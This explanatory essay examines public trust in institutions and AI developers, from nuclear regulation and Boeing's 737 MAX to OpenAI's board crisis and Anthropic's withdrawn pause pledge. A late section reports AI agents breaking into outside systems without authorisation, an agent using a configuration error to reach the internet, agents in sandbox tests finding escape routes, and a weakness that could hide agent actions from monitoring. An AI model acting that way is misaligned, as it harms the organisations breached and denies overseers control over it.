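Weapons plants also remained outside the new regulator's authority, and the agency that ran them continued to judge much of their safety. In June 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, to investigate environmental crimes. The plant's operator pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Congress had created an independent safety board for the weapons plants in 1988, but gave it power only to investigate and recommend. The energy secretary, whose department runs the plants, can reject the board's recommendations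 but must publish the reasons.

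## How public trust in institutions is won and lost

An independent regulator can reassure the public only if people believe it. The Atomic Energy Commission had hidden the dangers of its own work, so by the time Congress abolished it in 1974, Americans had good reason to doubt official statements about radiation. Psychologists have since studied how institutions lose trust and whether they can regain it, often using nuclear power as an example.

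### Slovic's asymmetry

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He and his colleagues asked 103 college students to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community and gave them 45 short news items about it. Some items were good news, such as careful staff training or five years without a problem, and others were bad, such as managers covering up a problem. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the managers and rated how strongly on a scale up to 7.

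Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the students' ratings and found that bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, while good news raised it by 3.07. Falsified records lowered trust the most. Of the good news, giving a board of local people the authority to close the plant raised trust the most, and gifts to local charities raised it the least. The students therefore valued residents' power to close the plant more than anything the managers might do well.

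Slovic thought that bad news affects trust more than good news does, for several reasons. Bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, whereas a day of safe operation at a reactor goes unreported. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. Once they distrust a company, they avoid it and interpret what it does unfavourably, so they miss evidence that might change their minds. Slovic considered this a side effect of American democracy, in which reporters, campaigners and rival experts all have reasons to publicise failures, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

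A careful reasoner would show much of the same asymmetry. Suppose honest managers have a 1 per cent chance of falsifying records in any year, and dishonest ones a 20 per cent chance. Someone who starts out thinking the managers are equally likely to be honest or dishonest should put the chance that they are honest at just under 5 per cent after one falsification. A clean year is much weaker evidence, because dishonest managers have clean years too. It would take about fourteen clean years to bring the estimate back to 50 per cent.

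### Prior attitudes and the kind of news

Many of Slovic's students may have disliked nuclear power before they read anything, which could explain part of his result. To test this, Eiser and his colleague Mathew White wrote six good and six bad news items and told people the items were about either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news affected trust more than good news did for the nuclear industry, but the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry.

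Other studies also found that existing opinions affect how people respond to news. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. People who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with firm views interpreted events to fit those views, but bad news still had more effect than good news on the undecided. Few people would have firm views about a new institution, so it might face the asymmetry that Slovic described.

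Eiser also had some evidence from a real disaster. Shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, he and his colleagues sent people a survey about nuclear power, including a plant about 16 kilometres away. When they surveyed the same people again after the accident, opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes strongly predicted their later ones. The accident had happened in another country under different managers, so respondents could reasonably treat it as weak evidence about their own plant.

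Eiser and White then divided Slovic's items into single events, such as an accident, and lasting policies, such as careful training.

| Average change in trust | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | +2.50 | −5.10 |
| Lasting policy | +3.64 | −4.35 |

A good policy raised trust more than a good event did, probably because people can infer from a policy how an institution acts on many occasions. In a second study designed to test this, good policies had about twice the effect of good events. Eiser and White advise institutions to build trust by adopting policies that constrain their own behaviour, rather than relying on publicising particular successes.

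Eiser and White also compared managers who told local people about a problem with managers who kept quiet. Trust rose when managers shut down the plant and warned residents because of an alarm that turned out to be faulty. It rose slightly less when they correctly detected a real danger and disclosed it. Trust fell sharply only when managers missed a real danger and hid their mistake. It fell much less if they admitted the mistake, even when it had led to a toxic leak. Eiser and White called these results preliminary, and managers who raised a false alarm every month would presumably lose the benefit. People in such experiments are also predicting how they would react to imaginary news, and their predictions may be wrong.

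### Siting nuclear waste in Nevada, Finland and Sweden

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and nobody can test a repository for that long. People who live near one therefore have to rely heavily on the word of those who build it.

In 1982 the US Congress told the Energy Department to compare several sites and plan for two nuclear waste repositories, so that no single region would carry the whole burden. In 1987, before the department had finished comparing the sites, Congress ordered it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state had no nuclear power stations, but the Atomic Energy Commission had tested its bombs there. Nevadans called the new law the "Screw Nevada bill". Their governor could object to the site, but a majority in both houses of Congress could override him, and Congress did so in 2002.

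In the early 1990s the nuclear industry ran television advertisements to reassure Nevadans, but Slovic and two colleagues found that about twice as many viewers became less favourable to the repository as became more favourable. In 2005 the Energy Department disclosed emails in which government scientists who studied water seepage at the site had written about making up records. Prosecutors brought no charges and the department had the work redone, but this was the kind of news that had damaged trust most in Slovic's study. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress soon stopped funding the project. By then the government had spent about $15 billion, and the country still has no permanent repository for this fuel.

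Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave the host municipality an absolute right to refuse a repository for spent nuclear fuel. Posiva, a company owned by the nuclear operators, studied four sites in detail and in 1999 proposed Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. The local council agreed in January 2000 by 20 votes to 7, parliament ratified the decision the next year, and Posiva began building in 2016.

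Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, met local protests when it drilled test holes in the 1970s and 1980s, so in the 1990s it asked municipalities to volunteer. Voters in Storuman and Malå said no in referendums, and SKB left both places. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, whose council approved the repository in 2020. Swedish law lets the national government override a municipality's refusal in some circumstances, but the government never had to do so.

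SKB's departure from Storuman was evidence that it would respect local votes, because a company that intended to ignore them would have had little reason to abandon a place it had already paid to study. A municipality with the right to refuse also needed less trust at the start, since it could allow a study and still stop the project if the company behaved badly. This protection ends when the council gives its final consent, but the waste stays permanently.

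The three countries differ in other ways that could explain the trust, so the right to refuse may not have produced it. Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived with nuclear power stations for decades and depended on them for jobs and taxes. Finns and Swedes also trust their authorities more than most people do. Money may have helped too, since the Swedish nuclear industry promised development projects to both of the last two candidates, with the larger share going to the one it did not choose.

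The level of government that holds the veto also matters. Officials in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, generally supported the repository, and most of the opposition came from the rest of Nevada. The project might have had a willing host if American law had let the county decide. In Britain, two borough councils in Cumbria voted in 2013 to continue looking for a site there, but the county council refused and the search stopped. The comparison shows that an imposed site can fail and a voluntary one can succeed, but not how often either happens or how much of the difference the veto explains.

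### Trust in Japan after Fukushima

The tsunami of March 2011 caused three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station to melt down, and Japanese people lost much of their trust in the authorities. The public relations firm Edelman surveys well-educated people who follow the news. In its 2011 survey, conducted before the disaster, 51 per cent of respondents in Japan trusted the government and about 75 per cent trusted energy companies. A year later, the figures were 25 and 29 per cent.

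Not every institution lost trust. In a Pew Research Center survey that spring, about 95 per cent of Japanese adults said the armed forces had responded well to the disaster. Only about 20 per cent said the same of the government, and 10 per cent of the plant's operator, TEPCO.

The authorities had also concealed what they knew. TEPCO did not admit until May that the fuel in three reactors had melted, and it acknowledged in 2016 that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". The government had computer forecasts of where the radiation would spread but at first did not publish them, and some residents of the town of Namie fled into the radiation's path. The surveys cannot separate the effect of the accident from that of the concealment, though Eiser and White's experiments suggest that both mattered.

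In 2012 Japan's government replaced its nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with a more independent one. Even so, no *Asahi Shimbun* poll found majority support for restarting reactors until February 2023. That change may have had little to do with trust, because energy prices had risen steeply after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### Whom the public trusts with AI

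Americans tend to doubt that AI companies would manage AI responsibly on their own, according to a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted on 16–18 September 2026 and reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that month, 73 per cent said that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, NDTV Profit reported.

A University of Southern California survey in October asked 2,980 Americans about their trust in big technology companies, though only in connection with data centres. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report that 71 per cent did not trust the companies "at all" to do what was best for society. Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names* reports that, in a poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, between 65 and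 81 per cent distrusted each technology executive named.

This distrust dates back to at least July 2023, when 82 per cent of 1,001 American voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, as Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported. It also extends to Britain, where about three in five people dislike AI companies, according to Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026), although disliking a company is not quite the same as distrusting it.

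Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports that he doubted any publicity campaign could change this view but thought "actually curing cancer" might. Eiser and White found that lasting policies raised trust more than single good events did, but a cure for cancer would be far more impressive than anything on Slovic's list.

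Americans do not have much more confidence in their government. In May, two-thirds of 2,064 adults told YouGov that government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News (2026). In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. About four in ten trusted neither party on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the University of Southern California survey, 59 per cent did not trust the national government at all on data centres, a smaller share than distrusted the technology companies.

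When pollsters offer independent experts as a choice, more people pick them than any other body. In October, Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Independent experts from outside the government and the AI industry came first with 48 per cent. A new federal agency got 33 per cent, and AI companies and an international organisation each got 21 per cent. Seventeen per cent trusted none of the bodies listed.

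Poll answers depend heavily on the options offered. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI and did not list independent experts as an option. The technology industry came narrowly first with 28 per cent, ahead of state governments with 26 and Congress with 24. The phrase "independent experts" also refers to no particular people, so respondents have no record to criticise. An actual panel would have named members, funders and eventually some mistakes, and its support might fall once people knew about them.

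Public trust in AI regulation varies widely between countries. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports a survey of 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries, conducted between February and May 2026. In the median country, 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35 per cent trusted the United States and 34 per cent trusted the European Union. The European Union had come first a year earlier, but that survey covered a different set of 25 countries, so the two results do not show a shift towards China. In half of the 12 countries, people trusted their own country more than any of the three. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru.

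### Wanting regulation from a distrusted government

Many Americans want the government to regulate AI even though they don't trust it to do it well. In a survey of 1,566 registered voters in May 2026, 58 per cent favoured more federal regulation of AI and 83 per cent distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). Since the two shares add up to 141 per cent, at least 41 per cent of the voters must have held both views.

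These views are consistent, because a voter may distrust the government and still distrust the companies more. Suppose she thinks an unregulated company has a 20 per cent chance of acting responsibly, good regulation would raise this to 80 per cent, and Congress has only a 30 per cent chance of regulating well. If bad regulation made no difference, the company's overall chance of acting responsibly would rise to 38 per cent. Even if bad regulation removed any chance of the company acting responsibly, the overall figure would be 24 per cent, which is still higher than without regulation. She should therefore favour regulation even though she expects Congress to do it badly.

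Voters can also remove a government but not a company's directors. Some of the poll questions are about what the government ought to do, and others are about what it will do. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Someone can believe that and still doubt, as the majority in the CBS poll did, that government policy will work.

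This reasoning applies to a government that writes rules for companies. It gives less support for letting the government own the most powerful AI systems, because the calculation leaves out the harm that officials themselves could do with them.

### Trust that people should not have placed

On 13 November 2026, YouGov asked Americans, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" The answers measure trust rather than trustworthiness, since few respondents can have had the chance to check how those leaders behave. Many probably rely on a general impression. Pew Research Center found that 57 per cent of Peruvians who liked China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 per cent of those who disliked it.

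A government can be popular without being reliable. In a KPMG study from early 2023, 86 per cent of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 45 per cent in Britain, according to Axios. The Chinese government might be better at regulating AI, but its citizens also hear less criticism of their government and may hesitate to criticise it to a stranger.

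Public trust and expert judgement also diverged over nuclear waste. Staff of the American nuclear regulator concluded in 2014 that the design of the Yucca Mountain repository met the long-term safety requirements, but Nevadans still opposed it. In Sweden, most local residents supported a planned repository at Forsmark in 2018, when a court wanted more proof that its copper canisters would resist corrosion. The government approved the repository in 2022.

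Before 2011, three-quarters of Edelman's Japanese respondents trusted energy companies, which included TEPCO. TEPCO had admitted in 2002 to years of falsifying safety records, and in 2008 its own engineers had calculated that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could hit its Fukushima Daiichi plant. The company had not built defences against a wave that high when the tsunami struck in 2011.

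## Whether AI developers can be relied on to restrain themselves

Leaving a dangerous technology to its developer means trusting the developer to do better than TEPCO did at Fukushima. There are reasons to hope that it will. The engineers who build a system usually understand it before any official does. A company can change an AI model within hours, whereas a legislature may spend two years on a law and finish after the models it covers have gone out of use. A company that causes a disaster also loses customers, investors and staff.

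Fear of losing money in a disaster restrains a company only if it thinks a disaster is fairly likely. Suppose that leaving out a safeguard saves $1 billion and a disaster would cost the company $20 billion. On average, the company gains by leaving the safeguard out unless doing so adds more than a 5 per cent chance of disaster. A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $50 billion and the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage to everyone else, the company gains on average by accepting any risk below 2 per cent to save the $1 billion, but the public would want it to avoid any risk above 0.1 per cent.

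### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so for decades it has let some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs on its behalf. World of Aviation reported that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees. Boeing's approval unit had about 1,500. Under this arrangement, accidents on American airliners killed only one passenger between early 2009 and the middle of 2018.

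In 2011 Boeing began developing the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. It relied on only one of the plane's two sensors. Airlines wanted a plane that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed that training. Boeing therefore had a reason to make MCAS sound minor.

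Boeing kept important facts from the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS misfired, and he called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, but the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not learn of the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion and admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

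In October 2018 a faulty sensor made MCAS, the flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX, push the plane's nose down more than twenty times, until it crashed into the Java Sea. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying. Its own analysis that December suggested there would be about fifteen more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. In March 2019 another faulty sensor brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

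*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed Boeing's engineering and lack of openness, and an FAA that had grown too close to the company. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the main factors the report identified included production pressure and a "culture of concealment". The Transportation Department Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the FAA had badly misunderstood MCAS even though it and Boeing had followed the established certification process.

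The crashes and the grounding of the fleet cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but even a loss that large did not ensure that the company restrained itself. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The agency was using those tests to decide whether the plane could fly again.

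In December 2020, Congress changed the rules on delegation to require the FAA to approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Managers who interfere with those employees can face fines. The FAA had already taken back the job of certifying each new MAX as fit to fly. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that two months after the law passed, the DOT Office of Inspector General still thought the FAA needed further reform. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations, but the office doubted that the FAA could spot the next serious danger through its oversight of Boeing's approval unit.

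In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The next month, experts whom Congress had asked to review the reforms reported that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against employees in the approval unit, for example through their pay. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying some new planes itself, alternating weeks with the agency's inspectors.

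The FAA never stopped delegating certification work to Boeing, because it needed the company's knowledge, but it had the power to ground Boeing's planes. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it, so restraint in AI depends much more on rules that developers have written for themselves.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a company to raise money from investors, capped their profits, and left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors' duty was to the mission rather than to the investors, and they could dismiss the chief executive.

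On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

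The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company together without him. They may have been wrong to dismiss him. A law firm that examined the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Employees who thought the directors were making a mistake were arguably acting as a check on them. But a board that had discovered a real danger would have faced the same threat from employees and investors.

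OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped the plan after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the business's directors and owned about 26 per cent of its shares. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and on safety questions the directors of the business must put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits. The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the terms they negotiated. However, nearly all the foundation's directors also joined the board of the business, so they are largely supervising themselves.

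### Anthropic's trust and published safety frameworks

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They gave the power to choose a majority of its directors to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees do not manage Anthropic, but they can use their appointments to replace directors who neglect its mission. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' agreement. No public dispute has yet shown whether the trustees could win a confrontation like the one OpenAI's directors lost.

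Anthropic also published the first safety framework, in September 2023. A safety framework is a developer's plan for testing its models and adding protections as the models become more dangerous. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted one.

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, as voluntary. The chief executive and a senior safety officer normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately and what to do about them. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve it. Employees can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound.

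Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, which is a small sum for companies that take in tens of billions of dollars a year. A developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes and explains the change. Anthropic complies through a document separate from its voluntary policy, so breaking that policy would not in itself break the law.

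| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's control of the business | The foundation's directors; the attorneys general of Delaware and California | OpenAI's directors, though the attorneys general can object |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company, and large long-standing shareholders | A large majority of shareholders |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's officers and directors | The directors, after consulting the trust |
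| A framework under California law | The state's attorney general | The developer, if it publishes its reasons |

The people who own or run a developer can loosen all of these arrangements, though in OpenAI's case they might have to persuade a public official first.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent protections. It withdrew the pledge on 24 February 2026.

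Anthropic's main reason for no longer binding itself to safety pauses was competition. It argued that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if one stopped to improve its safeguards while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also told the press there was "heightened competition" and too little effective regulation.

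Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments to act, but its tests could not show clearly whether one had. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

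According to Williams and Freund, the old pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the company would then have had to adopt very expensive protections or stop. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar incentive when a safety finding would have delayed its own tests.

Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it matches them. With four competitors, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting this standard, the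 chance that all four would meet it is 41 per cent. Anthropic would also have to find out whether they had, and competitors might withhold that information to protect trade secrets. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not promise to.

Critics replied that people had relied on the pledge. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it would not keep its promise, but argues that breaking it makes future cooperation between developers and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they were later tempted to abandon it. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people who break promises should be held accountable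 even when breaking them is the right decision.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, defended the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and the long debate that followed. He had always expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and he was surprised to have seen so few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Another defender argued that the old policy had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that this did not rule out changing the policy later. A critic answered that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

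The critic is right about what a commitment is, but Karnofsky may still be right about the policy, since stopping alone might have achieved little. But outsiders most need a pledge when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected that to happen. Announcing the change in advance was more honest than breaking the pledge on the day of a release, and it gave others time to adjust. It also gave them reason to trust Anthropic's next pledge less. Williams and Freund, who came to see the new policy fairly favourably, had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

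### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. During 2026, agents from more than one developer entered systems without authorisation. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

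OpenAI then searched its records and found more cases. On 18 June, one of its unreleased models had obtained non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model took no personal health records. Government documents released in November show that OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. It sent the notice to a publicly listed email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The prime minister told the public about the breach in late September.

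OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had learned that it was better to inform people early. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

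That admission makes the companies' records hard to compare. If OpenAI had kept quiet, it might look more trustworthy in Australia. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it is spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of data for other cases. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. Its agents may have behaved better there, or the company may have searched less thoroughly. Australia is considering a law that would make developers report such incidents, and OpenAI said it would welcome one. Such a law would shorten delays like the one over Medicare, but it would not uncover breaches the developer has missed.

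### Pauses in training and a shelved release

The developers also stopped some of their own work. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models.

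OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on 23 October. The day before, two outside safety groups reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

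OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised.

The September pause was weak as a costly signal of good intentions. It lasted eleven days, about 3 per cent of a year's training, and OpenAI could resume whenever it liked, as Gorbachev could when he halted nuclear tests in 1985. Shelving a finished model was probably more expensive, because OpenAI gave up revenue and let competitors catch up. But a company that cared only about profit might also hold back a product that could break into other people's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits. The pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, but not that it would stop for a year.

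### Competence, motive or constraint

The break-ins are mainly evidence against the developers' competence, because the companies did not want them and suffered for them, but could not reliably contain their own agents. The September tests are slight evidence in OpenAI's favour, because it found and repaired weaknesses it had previously missed.

It is harder to tell whether the delay over Medicare was poor organisation or concealment. Writing to a public email address looks more like poor organisation, but four weeks of silence also suited the company. Boeing's concealment is clearer evidence about motive, because it had a financial reason to play down MCAS and admitted that its employees had deceived the regulator.

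Boeing's case, OpenAI's board crisis and Anthropic's withdrawn pledge are also evidence about whether others can constrain a company. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX but did not know enough about MCAS to do so. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not make the staff accept his dismissal. Nobody outside the companies could have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its pledge or kept OpenAI's training paused after 1 October.

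The evidence that AI developers have good motives is weaker than the evidence about their competence or constraints. They disclosed breaches that others might never have found and gave up some time and revenue. But disclosure came late in the Medicare case, the pauses were short, and a self-interested company that expected new laws and lawsuits might have done the same.

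## Whether governments should hold powerful AI

If developers cannot be relied on to restrain themselves, there are several other proposals for controlling powerful AI, each of which reduces one danger but increases another. A government could take over the work of building the most capable AI, several governments could share that work, or governments could agree to ban it. Powerful AI could also be given to so many people that nobody can use it to dominate the rest.

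### A national or allied project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have to take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. He thought that a start-up could not protect its models from Chinese spies, and that its chief executive would have enormous power with no legislature or court to check it. American institutions, by contrast, have restrained presidents for more than two centuries, though imperfectly. Aschenbrenner imagined developers working for the government much as arms manufacturers do, with allied democracies as partners. He argued that a comfortable lead over China would let the project slow down if it discovered a danger. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended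 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals such as China would see a US government project to build powerful AI as a bid for lasting dominance and might sabotage it before it was finished, by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. Researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, also doubted the argument that a single project would be more secure. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they pointed out that one project is easier to guard than several but is also a more attractive target for theft. They thought a single project was probably a bad idea overall because it would concentrate power.

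### An international monopoly

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three ways for states to govern AI together. One is to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty and add rules on how the states that have the technology may use it. This has the best historical precedent, but it may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. Another is to accept limits on AI and verify that other states keep to them. This would cover more risks, but they found no clear example of major powers holding back a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

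Their last option is an international monopoly, which many scholars and policymakers favoured early in the nuclear era. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that, although it might erode national sovereignty, it deserves another look because it would need less invasive monitoring. This is probably because any work outside the monopoly would itself be a warning, as in the 1946 plan for atomic energy. They do not endorse a monopoly, and they say it is too soon to tell which option is most feasible. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in a 2023 proposal called MAGIC, under which a single international facility would develop advanced AI while its member states banned everyone else from doing so.

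An AI monopoly would lack one safeguard of the 1946 plan, the long delay between seizing a plant and having a useful arsenal. A trained AI model is a computer file, which a member state could copy within hours. The state would still need many chips to run the model at scale, so the other members could gain some time by spreading the chips among many countries.

### Open models and stronger defences

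Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather speed up technologies that favour defence. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he recommended work on cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software that is much harder to hack, so that people would not need a powerful guardian. He also described nine polls of his Twitter followers. In each, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body monopolise it. His followers are not typical of the public, but the polls did cover several possible monopolists.

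In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades because organisations are slow to adopt it, which would give people time to adjust. They doubt that governments can limit powerful models to a few developers, since the knowledge to build them is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that trying to do so would make society more fragile, because everyone would rely on those developers' safeguards. A safeguard inside one model can't stop fraudulent messages written by another, but an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

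Open models make it easier to disperse powerful AI. A developer releases one by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. Kapoor, Narayanan and others argue that critics should judge an open model by how much it adds to what people can already do with tools such as a search engine. That test is sensible, but the result may differ for each new model.

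### A treaty against building superintelligence

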